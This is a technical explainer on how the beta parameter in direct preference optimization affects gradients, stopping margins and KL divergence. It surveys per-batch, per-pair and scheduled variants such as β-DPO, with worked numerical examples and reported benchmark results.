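# Adaptive beta in direct preference optimization: per-batch, per-pair and scheduled KL strength

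## Direct preference optimization and its beta parameter

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, and an annotator (a person or another model) has chosen one and rejected the other. Training raises the model's probability of the chosen responses and lowers its probability of the rejected ones.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people like, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function. That loss contains a single adjustable number, beta (β), which sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting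 point. Developers usually choose one beta and keep it for the whole run, but several research groups have tried varying it.

### From a reward to a loss

Researchers call the frozen starting model the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a system that chooses outputs. The reference policy has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on good example answers. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference policy gives response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the same probability under the model in training.

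The KL divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the trained model. It equals zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model assigns more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy.

RLHF looks for the model that maximises

average reward r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

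A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, a language model optimized for reward can drift toward text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π_opt. So the best policy is the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of reward over beta. Take two responses whose rewards differ by 1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between them by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 7.4 at β =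 0.5.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every possible response. DPO gets around it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under that model, the probability that an annotator prefers response y_w to response y_l is σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Solving the formula for π_opt for the reward gives

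r(x,y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference. What remains is

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(βΔ),

Δ = [log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)].

Fitting this model to the labels by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, which is −log σ(βΔ) averaged over the pairs. The preference margin Δ is the change in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference policy, minus the same change for the rejected response. Multiplying Δ by a fixed base value of beta, β₀, gives the scaled margin M = β₀Δ, also called the implicit reward margin because β log(π/π_ref) acts as a reward. Methods that vary beta need the fixed β₀ so that margins stay comparable as beta changes.

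### One pair, with numbers

The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model handles), so values around −100 are common. The four numbers below are invented.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference policy | −120 | −110 |
| Log-probability, trained model | −115 | −117 |
| Change | +5 | −7 |

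The margin is Δ = 5 − (−7) = 12. At β = 0.1, the product βΔ is 1.2, σ(1.2) is about 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. Before training, the two models are identical, so Δ = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for any beta. If training had moved the margin the wrong way, to Δ = −12, the loss would be about 1.46.

The reference policy favoured the rejected response by 10 units of log-probability, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on beta and how far the model's preference has moved from the reference. At β = 0.5, the same four numbers give βΔ = 6 and a loss of about 0.0025, as if the model had almost nothing left to learn from the pair. Beta also scales the pair's gradient.

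### The datasets and scores that recur

Most experiments on beta draw on three preference datasets. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH, or HH-RLHF) consists of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each ending in two replies and a human label for the better one. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) counts 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs in HH. The Reddit TL;DR dataset contains forum posts with summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues gathered human preferences between summaries for it.

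*UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a preference dataset of the same name that uses GPT-4 instead of human annotators. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each of roughly 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In the version that DPO experiments commonly use, the chosen response is the answer with the highest overall score and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three, so a pair may set the best answer against a close runner-up or against the worst of the four. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. UltraFeedback gave the best average score over their benchmarks, which helps explain its popularity.

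The usual measure of success is a win rate. A strong model acts as judge, reading a prompt with two answers in random order, one from the model under test and one from a baseline, and picking the better one. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Their baseline was the chosen reply on HH and a reference summary on TL;DR, so 50% means parity with the dataset's own good answers. When they compared DPO summaries with those of a competing RLHF system, GPT-4 agreed with a human 67% of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (65%). When one side's summaries were much worse, human agreement rose to 87%. GPT-4 also favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, until the researchers changed its instructions to ask for conciseness.

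AlpacaEval 2 standardises this kind of test. It has 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of those probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that answer length distorts this rate. Telling the baseline model itself to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score from 50% to 64.3%. The paper's correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how difficult the prompt is, and how the two answers differ in length. Setting the length term to zero then gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the verbose baseline scored 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users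 vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Correcting win rates for length can reverse a ranking. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure. In its Llama-3-8B results, DPO beats SimPO (a variant without a reference policy) by 39.5% to 37.7% on raw win rate but loses by 41.8% to 44.0% on the length-controlled win rate. A claimed gain of two points therefore means little unless the reader knows which score it refers to.

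### The usual fixed values

Most published runs use a beta between 0.01 and 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for TL;DR, and wrote that they had not meaningfully tuned beta. Ivison and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in pilot runs on HH and UltraFeedback and settled on 0.01.

The best value of beta differs between models. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched from 0.005 to 1.0 for plain DPO and chose 0.005, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.01 for four models, so two of the choices were the lowest value searched. The best value also differs with the data. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), where a model had judged its own training pairs, the best run used a beta of 5 and solved 13.56% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 5.06% at a beta of 0.1.

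Small changes in beta can matter much less. On HH with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports DPO reward scores of 0.609, 0.611 and 0.597 at betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

### Why one beta for every pair looks doubtful

A single beta treats every pair the same. The main objection in *SP^2DPO* (2026) is that this amounts to assuming that safety violations and small matters of style are equally informative. In some real preference pairs, the rejected answer is plainly wrong, and any careful reader would label them the same way. Others depend on taste; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. Some labels are mistakes. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) similarly sorts pairs into clean, tied and flipped.

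Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary. *PORT* (2026) cites a range of 20% to 40% for commonly used datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets. The flagged share ranged from 1.4% for a safety dataset to 48% for SHP, a set of human preferences, with 6% for UltraFeedback and 39% for HH. Flagged labels aren't necessarily wrong. The two replies in HH are often close, so many of its flagged labels may reflect honest disagreement. Still, the differences between datasets are far too large to be explained by the tool alone. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the fifth of the data with the weakest preferences made a reward model markedly worse on test data, and flipping the labels that looked wrong improved it.

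None of this fully refutes the use of a single beta. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't treat labels as certain, since it puts the chance of either label near one half when two responses have nearly equal rewards. Cho and colleagues therefore overstate the case a little when they write that DPO takes every label to be completely reliable. But a typical dataset has one label per pair, and for one pair taken alone the loss −log σ(βΔ) keeps falling as Δ grows, with no finite minimum. A label that is close to a coin flip therefore pushes Δ up just as a reliable one does, unless similar pairs with opposite labels happen to cancel its effect.

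The standard derivation also assumes that annotator noise is the same for every pair. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, represents the noise as an explicit quantity s, which the usual formula sets to 1. Beta then equals the KL coefficient divided by s, so it reflects annotator noise as well as controlling distance from the reference policy. If s varies between pairs, beta should too, with smaller values where the labels are noisier. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a per-pair beta.

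There is some experimental support for using a higher beta when the chosen and rejected replies are far apart. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained small Pythia models on HH and on a synthetic copy in which a fine-tuned Pythia model had written the rejected replies, which widened the gap within each pair. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33% on the original data, but a higher beta helped on the synthetic data. The datasets differ in more than the size of the gap, however, since the synthetic rejected replies came from the same family of models that was being trained. The result also doesn't show that pairs within one dataset need different values, because it could simply mean that beta should be tuned for each dataset.

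The direction of the result fits the noise argument if close pairs have noisier labels. Wu and colleagues instead consider close pairs more informative and deserving of stronger updates, and they treat a larger beta as the cautious setting. *SP^2DPO* describes a larger beta as producing stronger updates. The two descriptions of beta cannot both be right in general, and the gradient shows when each one is.

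Researchers have varied beta in four ways. Some methods recompute it for each batch, the group of pairs processed in one training step, and use the same value for every pair in the batch. Others compute a separate value for each pair during training, from the model's current margin on that pair. Others fix each pair's value before training, based on an estimate of how strong or trustworthy the preference is. The rest use one value for all pairs and change it on a schedule from one training step to the next.

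## What changing beta does to a training step

In the DPO loss, beta sets the margin at which a pair stops moving the model and scales the gradient that moves the model towards that margin. Raising beta reduces that margin and makes a pair's early steps larger and its later steps smaller. Researchers tend to describe only one of beta's two effects, so the same change looks cautious to some and forceful to others.

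### The margin at which a pair stops

Suppose many annotators have judged the same two responses, and a share p of them preferred y_w. Each label for y_w adds −log σ(βΔ) to the loss, and each label for y_l adds −log σ(−βΔ). The derivative of the average loss with respect to Δ is

−β · [p − σ(βΔ)].

Gradient descent raises Δ for as long as σ(βΔ), the model's predicted preference for y_w, is below p. It stops when the two are equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), so the stopping point is where βΔ equals the reward gap:

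Δ = (reward gap) / β.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) derives the same update and stopping point while comparing ways to sample pairs. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives the same margin from the formula for the optimal policy.

If 73% of annotators prefer y_w, the reward gap is 1, and training settles at Δ = 10 when β = 0.1 and at Δ = 2 when β = 0.5. A higher β leaves the model closer to the reference policy, as expected of a KL penalty coefficient.

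With the usual single label per pair, p is 1. Unanimous labels imply an infinite reward gap (Rho, 2025, *Margin Adaptive DPO*), so the stopping margin is infinite at any beta. How far the pair's margin moves before the run ends depends on the size of its gradient, so that size matters as much as the stopping point.

### How hard a pair pushes

For one pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters is −β·σ(−βΔ)·∇Δ, where ∇Δ is the direction in parameter space that raises Δ fastest. The gradient weight is the factor in front:

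w = β·σ(−βΔ) = β / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

Beta appears in it twice. The leading β grows as beta rises, while σ(−βΔ) shrinks if Δ is positive. Differentiating with respect to beta shows which effect is stronger:

dw/dβ = σ(−βΔ) · [1 − βΔ·σ(βΔ)].

The first factor is always positive, so the bracket decides the sign. The bracket is zero when βΔ = 1 + e^(−βΔ), which gives βΔ ≈ 1.28. Raising beta strengthens the pair's push on the model when βΔ is below that value and weakens it when βΔ is above. At the threshold, the model predicts the label with a probability of about 0.78. If training has moved a pair the wrong way, so that Δ is negative, the bracket exceeds 1 and a higher beta always strengthens the push.

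The table gives the gradient weight for three margins. The middle row is the pair worked through earlier, with Δ = 12.

| Margin | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 2 | 0.0238 | 0.0450 | 0.0803 |
| Δ = 12 | 0.0177 | 0.0231 | 0.0166 |
| Δ = 40 | 0.0060 | 0.0018 | 0.000067 |

Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 more than triples the weight on the first pair and makes the weight on the last pair about 90 times smaller. The weight on the pair at Δ = 12 hardly changes, because it rises to a peak near β = 0.107 (1.28 divided by 12) and then falls.

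The columns also show how much each pair counts relative to the others in a batch. The pair at Δ = 2 counts four times as much as the pair at Δ = 40 when β = 0.05, 25 times as much when β = 0.1, and about 1,200 times as much when β = 0.2. A higher beta therefore concentrates training on pairs that the model has barely learned or has learned the wrong way round.

### Cautious or forceful

Rho follows Wu and colleagues in treating a high beta as the cautious setting. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the forceful one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns that with a large beta the policy moves aggressively and risks forgetting.

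Rho's argument concerns the end of training. For a given reward gap, a smaller beta requires a larger change in log-probabilities, so a model trained to completion ends up further from the reference. He and colleagues argue from the gradient, and they are right about the first steps, when every margin is close to zero and the gradient weight is close to β/2. Their claim that a small beta anchors the model to the reference is true only if the run stops early or makes little progress. The *Guide* justifies its warning by saying that a large beta needs a large margin, which is backwards, because the margin needed is the reward gap divided by beta.

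So the dispute is partly about how far a typical run gets, and experiments can settle that.

### A dead zone, a peak and a decline

In August 2026 Kruzhilov published a sweep of beta at a fixed learning rate, training Qwen3-4B on 36,299 human preference pairs from HelpSteer3. The optimizer was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters by just the learning rate times the gradient.

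At the start of training, all margins are zero, so the gradient should be proportional to beta. At the first logged step, the measured gradient divided by beta was constant to within about 2% for betas from 0.0005 to 0.01.

Over five random seeds, the average final KL divergence per token was 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54 at betas of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. It rose about 20-fold as beta increased to 0.002, then fell at 0.01. If beta acted only as the strength of a KL penalty, the divergence would have fallen with each increase in beta.

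A denser sweep, with one to five runs per beta value, covers more of the usual range. The table shows some of the results, measured on held-out pairs at the epoch where each run ranked those pairs most accurately. The last column is beta times the median margin, for comparison with the 1.28 threshold.

| β | KL per token | Median Δ | β × median Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 10 | 0.005 |
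| 0.001 | 0.353 | 18 | 0.018 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 87 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 49 | 0.49 |
| 0.04 | 0.130 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 0.075 | 0.066 | 19 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 14 | 2.8 |

Kruzhilov explains the shape with a simple model. Suppose a pair stops mattering once its gradient weight falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for random noise, the decaying learning rate and the limited length of the run. The weight starts at β/2. If β is below 2τ, the pair is under the tolerance from the outset and the policy hardly moves, which is the dead zone. For larger betas, setting β·σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives the margin where movement ends:

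Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

This margin rises with beta, peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and then falls roughly as log(β/τ)/β. At the peak, βΔ is again 1.28, because a small change in beta there leaves the gradient weight unchanged.

The fitted tolerance is about 0.0006, which puts the upper edge of the dead zone near β = 0.0012. The curve has the right shape, but the fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the tolerance was fitted to the same sweep. The model also describes only a single pair, and at β = 0.0025 it predicts a margin of 429, while the measured average is 152. The run at β = 0.0005, well inside the dead zone, still moved a little. The rise and fall in KL divergence was measured directly, so it doesn't depend on the model.

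From β = 0.01 upwards, a range that covers most published settings, the KL divergence falls steadily. In this experiment, raising β therefore kept the policy closer to the reference model over the usual range and moved it further away only at unusually small values. The decline begins well before the median pair reaches the threshold, probably because a minority of pairs have very large margins. At β = 0.0025, the top 5% of held-out pairs had Δ above 700, so their βΔ was already above 1.7.

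In Kruzhilov's model, the peak's location depends on the learning rate, because the tolerance is inversely proportional to it. A learning rate ten times smaller would move the peak from about 0.003 to about 0.03, inside the range that people use. Two groups with different learning rates could therefore sweep the same betas on the same data and reach opposite conclusions about what a higher beta does.

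### A loss that separates the two jobs

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by beta and subtract a constant, so that the loss is zero when Δ = 0:

L = (1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2).

The gradient weight is now σ(−βΔ), without the leading β. At zero margin it is one half for any beta. For positive margins it falls as beta rises, so the 1.28 threshold, the dead zone and the peak all disappear. The margin where movement ends is proportional to 1/β. As beta approaches zero the loss becomes −Δ/2, which pushes every pair equally hard whatever its margin. Kruzhilov found that this setting was less stable than any positive beta.

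When all pairs share one beta, the normalised loss has the same minimum as ordinary DPO, because dividing a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. Under SGD, the two losses also produce the same updates if the learning rate for the normalised loss is beta times the one for ordinary DPO. Consistent with this, their length-controlled win rates over eight paired seeds on HelpSteer3 were similar, at 54.7% for ordinary DPO and 55.5% for the normalised loss (p = 0.63). The advantage of the normalised loss is that beta and the learning rate can be tuned separately and loss values become more informative; Kruzhilov doesn't present it as an improvement in quality. The ordinary loss depends only on the product βΔ, so two runs can have nearly identical loss curves and very different win rates.

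When beta varies by pair, normalising also changes the pairs' relative weights, because it divides each pair's loss by its own β_i. Each pair keeps its own stopping point, the reward gap divided by β_i, but the new weights can move the overall minimum. Both He et al. and Lee, Han et al. (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, put β_i into the ordinary loss without normalising. In these methods, β_i sets a pair's stopping point and also its weight during training.

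Most relatives of DPO, including SimPO, have the same leading factor of beta in their gradients. IPO is an exception because it replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance between Δ and a target of 1/(2β). Its initial gradient is proportional to 1/β, so a lower beta makes the first steps larger. A beta that works for DPO is therefore little help in choosing one for IPO.

### What Adam cancels and what it leaves

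SGD makes these effects easy to see, but most DPO runs use Adam or its close variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then moves the parameter by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. Write m and v for the averages without the leading β. Restoring a fixed β multiplies the numerator by β and √v by β as well. Dividing through gives m / (√v + ε/β), so beta cancels as long as ε/β is small compared with √v.

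Kruzhilov used gradient logs to estimate how small beta must be before Adam stops cancelling the leading factor of beta in the gradient. At the start of training, Adam's steps shrink to half size at a beta of about 10⁻⁵ for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on HH, and at about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. Both values drop by a factor of ten or more as training proceeds. Runs with AdamW on UltraFeedback agree with the estimate: at betas of 10⁻⁶ and below the policy stayed near the reference, while at 0.001 it learned clearly. Published betas are thousands of times larger than these limits, so in most runs with a fixed beta in the usual range, Adam removes the leading factor almost entirely and training behaves much as it would with the normalised loss.

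Varying beta between pairs brings the forceful reading back. The gradient of a batch of B pairs is

−(1/B) · Σ β_i·σ(−β_iΔ_i)·∇Δ_i,

and Adam rescales only this sum. Multiplying every β_i by ten leaves the leading factors' effect unchanged, but their ratios within the batch survive. He and colleagues assign betas between 0.03 and 0.3. At the start of training, a pair at the top of that range counts ten times as much as a pair at the bottom, with Adam or without it.

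A beta shared within each batch but changing from batch to batch falls in between. With common settings, m averages over roughly the last ten steps and v over roughly the last thousand. If beta doubles for a single batch, that batch's gradient counts double in m while v barely changes, so Adam doesn't cancel the increase. If beta drifts over many thousands of steps, v follows it and the leading factor mostly cancels. So a slow schedule acts mainly through σ(−βΔ), while a beta that jumps between batches also changes the batches' relative weights.

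### Why a per-pair beta is not a loss weight

Since a per-pair beta changes how much each pair counts, one might try to get the same effect more simply, by keeping one global beta, β̄, and multiplying each pair's loss by a fixed weight w_i. He and colleagues prove that this can't work in general. The two approaches give pair i the same gradient only if

β_i·σ(−β_iΔ) = w_i·β̄·σ(−β̄Δ).

Solving for w_i gives a ratio that depends on Δ unless β_i = β̄. The margin moves during training, so no constant weight can match it. For β_i = 0.2 and β̄ = 0.1, the weight required is:

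| Δ | −12 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required weight | 2.39 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 0.72 | 0.037 |

With these two betas, the ratio takes any given value at no more than two margins, so one pair that passes through three different margins rules out a constant weight. The proof compares the two gradients pair by pair, which requires the pairs' directions ∇Δ to be linearly independent. Otherwise, a change in one pair's weight could make up for a change in another's. This is a mild assumption with millions of trainable parameters and a modest batch.

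At Δ = 0, a per-pair beta and a loss weight of w_i = β_i/β̄ give the same gradient, because both sigmoids equal one half. The gap between them grows with (β_i − β̄)Δ, so they stay close for small margins. In the example, the pair with the higher beta starts with a gradient twice as large as it would have at β̄. Its gradient falls to the same size as at β̄ when Δ ≈ 8.8, and is smaller after that. The median held-out margins in Kruzhilov's sweep were above 8.8 at every beta, so a full training run gets well past the stage where a per-pair beta and a loss weight are interchangeable. A very short run may not, and comparing the two on such a run would probably show no difference.

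Per-pair weights and per-pair betas also differ in the margin at which a pair's derivative reaches zero. With repeated labels, a weight multiplies the whole derivative −β̄·[p − σ(β̄Δ)] and leaves the zero at the same margin, while a per-pair beta moves it to the reward gap divided by β_i. A weight can move the zero only if it depends on which response the annotator chose, as the weight in Rho's method does.

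### Beta by prompt and beta by pair

The KL penalty keeps its meaning when beta depends only on the prompt, even though the derivation of DPO uses a single beta. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) solves the penalised objective separately for each prompt, and the solution for one prompt doesn't constrain the solution for any other. Each prompt x can therefore have its own β(x), and the rest of the DPO derivation still holds. The same derivation shows that multiplying the reward and the KL coefficient by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so halving beta for a prompt is equivalent to doubling all the rewards for that prompt.

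A beta that depends on the pair can set stopping margins that no single policy can meet. For example, suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. By definition, the margin of A over C equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. At β = 0.1 for all pairs, the stopping margins are 10 for A–B, 10 for B–C and 20 for A–C, and one policy can meet all three. If beta is raised to 0.4 for A–C alone, on the cautious principle that a wide gap needs a high beta, the stopping margin for that pair becomes 2/0.4 = 5. The other two pairs still require 10 each, which would put A ahead of C by 20, so no policy can meet all three.

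If the labels in such data follow the Bradley–Terry model and the three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest when A leads B by about 3, B leads C by about 3, and A leads C by about 6. This compromise leaves all three pairs away from their stopping points. The pair with the high beta ends up closest, because its larger beta also gives it a larger share of the gradient.

Lee and colleagues set beta pair by pair and acknowledge that DPO's closed-form solution assumes a fixed beta, which appears in every term of Z(x). They justify this by treating DPO as a classifier that predicts which of two responses is better. Beta is the classifier's inverse temperature, which controls how sharply the prediction changes with the margin. A classifier can have a different temperature for each example without contradiction, but beta then no longer measures the strength of a KL penalty.

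Conflicts of this kind arise only where a dataset compares several responses to the same prompt. He et al. removed duplicate prompts from UltraFeedback, which left one pair per prompt, so each β_i can formally be treated as a β(x). But its value still depends on which two responses the dataset contains. Two other responses to the same prompt would have produced a different beta, and the trained model has to assign probabilities to all of them.

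A sounder defence is Kruzhilov's noise interpretation, in which β_i is a shared KL coefficient divided by the label noise s_i. In the example, if the shared coefficient is 0.1 and s is 1 for A–B and B–C but 0.25 for A–C, beta for A–C is again 0.4. Annotators are then far more reliable on the wide gap and prefer A to C 99.97% of the time, because σ(2/0.25) = σ(8). Training settles where βΔ = 8, so Δ = 20, and the A–C margin again equals the sum of the other two.

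The same betas are thus consistent if they match the real noise in the labels, but they contradict each other if the noise is equal across pairs. One label per pair isn't enough to tell which case holds, because the DPO likelihood contains only the ratio of the KL coefficient to the noise. Evidence about the noise s_i has to come from elsewhere, such as repeated labels, an outside judge or the behaviour of similar pairs.

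## Setting beta for each batch from reward margins, with outlier filtering

The idea of varying beta in DPO goes back to β-DPO (Wu et al., NeurIPS 2024). β-DPO recomputes beta for every batch from the model's current reward margins, and it drops about a fifth of the pairs in each batch from training because they look like outliers.

### The experiments behind the rule

The method grew out of the HH test mentioned earlier, in which a higher beta hurt results on the original data but improved them on a synthetic copy with a wider gap between the replies. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters for one pass through the data. They call the original HH pairs "low gap", reasoning that one model wrote both replies. In the "high gap" synthetic copy, a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia wrote the rejected replies. On an even mix of the two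 datasets, the win rate changed less regularly as beta rose.

Wu and colleagues argue that a low beta leads to overfitting on pairs with wide reward margins. The stopping margins from the previous section suggest a similar explanation. When nearly everyone would prefer the chosen reply, the stopping margin is very large, and the pair keeps pulling the model away from the reference policy until its gradient fades, which happens sooner with a higher beta.

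Wu and colleagues also plotted the scaled margin M of the HH training pairs under the 2.8-billion-parameter model and found long tails on both sides. They think the model has little left to learn from pairs in the upper tail and that pairs in the lower tail may be mislabelled, and they treat both groups as outliers.

### How the rule sets beta

For each pair i, the method takes the scaled margin M_i = β₀Δ_i, with β₀ usually 0.1. The most direct rule gives each pair its own beta:

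β_i = β₀ · [1 + α(M_i − M₀)].

Here M₀ is a reference level and α sets how strongly beta reacts to the margin. At α = 0 the rule reduces to ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues expected this version to make training unstable, so they replaced the pair's own margin with the average over the batch:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α(mean M − M₀)].

With α = 0.6, a batch whose average M lies 0.5 above M₀ gets a beta 30% above β₀. M₀ is itself a moving average of the batch means,

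M₀ ← 0.9·M₀ + 0.1·(mean M),

and a second moving average, σ_M, follows the standard deviation of M within each batch in the same way. (It has nothing to do with the logistic function σ.)

The filter uses both averages. It gives each pair the sampling weight

exp(−(M_i − M₀)² / (2σ_M²)),

a bell curve centred on M₀, and then draws 80% of the batch at random without replacement. A pair two standard deviations from M₀ has about one-seventh of the weight of a pair at the centre, and a pair three standard deviations away has about one-ninetieth. In their conference slides, Wu and colleagues note that they don't offer the filter as a new technique, only as something that makes training more stable.

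One training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 64 pairs and compute M for each.
2. Update M₀ and σ_M from the whole batch.
3. Draw 51 of the 64 pairs using the sampling weights.
4. Compute beta.
5. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on the 51 pairs with that beta, and update the model.

The paper's algorithm doesn't specify whether the mean in step 4 covers all 64 pairs or only the 51 left after filtering. The paper says the filter is meant to protect the estimate of beta from outliers, which only makes sense if the mean covers the 51. The rule needs no separate reward model, and it adds almost no computation because DPO already computes every log-probability in these formulas.

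### A batch of four

Suppose a batch has four pairs with M = 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 9.0, and that M₀ and σ_M are both 1 beforehand, with α = 0.6 and β₀ = 0.1. The batch mean is 3.0, so step 2 raises M₀ to 1.2 and σ_M to about 1.25.

Without the filter, beta is 0.1 · [1 + 0.6 · (3.0 − 1.2)] = 0.208. With the filter, the method keeps three of the four pairs. It almost always drops the pair at 9.0, which has a sampling weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.85 or more for the others. The mean of the remaining pairs is 1.0, so beta is 0.1 · [1 + 0.6 · (1.0 − 1.2)] = 0.088.

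The table shows the gradient weight of each pair at both values, and at the fixed beta of ordinary DPO.

| M | Fixed beta, 0.1 | No filter, 0.208 | Filter, 0.088 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0378 | 0.0543 | 0.0345 |
| 1.0 | 0.0269 | 0.0231 | 0.0258 |
| 1.5 | 0.0182 | 0.0088 | 0.0186 |
| 9.0 | 0.00001 | about 0 | dropped |

Under ordinary DPO, the outlier has about 1/3,000 of the weight of the first pair, so it does no harm unless the method averages it into a beta that the other pairs share. With a beta of 0.208, the first pair has six times the weight of the third, compared with twice the weight at a fixed beta of 0.1. The filter's upper limit therefore mostly prevents harm that the batch-level rule would otherwise cause.

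Dropping an outlier on the lower side does change what the model learns. Under ordinary DPO, a pair at M = −9 has a weight of almost exactly 0.1, more than twice that of any pair in the table. Dropping it helps if the label is wrong and hurts if the pair is just hard.

With the filter on, beta ends up slightly below 0.1, although the three ordinary pairs average exactly the old M₀. This happens because the outlier enters M₀ before the filter removes it from the batch. M₀ then stays slightly too high for the next ten or so batches, which lowers their betas too. The effect is small in a batch of 64, where a pair 8 units above the rest raises the mean by only 0.125 and M₀ by about 0.01.

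### How far beta moves when batches are random

Training code normally shuffles the data, so each batch is a random sample, and its expected mean is close to M₀. In a half-and-half mixture of low-gap and high-gap pairs, most batches of 64 contain between 28 and 36 pairs of each kind. A batch-level beta can therefore respond only to chance differences between batches. It can't give the high-gap pairs a high beta and the low-gap pairs a low one, which the motivating experiment seems to call for.

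The size of those differences depends on the number of pairs in the average. Suppose M has a standard deviation of 2 across the dataset (an invented figure) and α = 0.6. Ignoring the filter, beta then varies by about 14% around β₀ with 64 pairs and by about 40% with 8. With one pair, the rule becomes the per-pair version and beta varies by more than 100%. With a very large batch, the rule becomes ordinary DPO with a fixed beta.

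A steady rise in margins over training has little effect on beta, because M₀ lags behind the mean by just nine steps' worth of growth. If the average M climbs from 0 to 2 over the roughly 2,500 steps of one pass through HH, the lag is about 0.007, which raises beta by less than half a percent.

Wu and colleagues raise beta for batches with large margins to make the updates more cautious, but this has the opposite effect, at least early in training. A higher beta weakens a pair's push only when βΔ is above about 1.28, which at β₀ means M above 1.28. Nearly all margins are below that at this stage, so the rule pushes hardest on the batches that the model already separates best. Adam does not cancel this, because beta changes from one batch to the next.

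### What each part contributes

On the HH test prompts, with GPT-4 comparing each model's answer with the dataset's chosen reply, Wu and colleagues report the following win rates.

| Pythia model | DPO | Batch-level beta alone | Beta and filter | Gain in points | Gain as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 26.19 | 27.15 | 30.18 | 3.99 | 15.23% |
| 1.4B | 42.78 | 43.51 | 48.67 | 5.89 | 13.77% |
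| 2.8B | 51.51 | 55.19 | 57.07 | 5.56 | 10.79% |

The paper's introduction claims improvements above 10%, referring to the relative gains in the last column, where each gain is divided by the baseline. The smallest model gains the fewest points but has the largest percentage gain because its baseline is so low.

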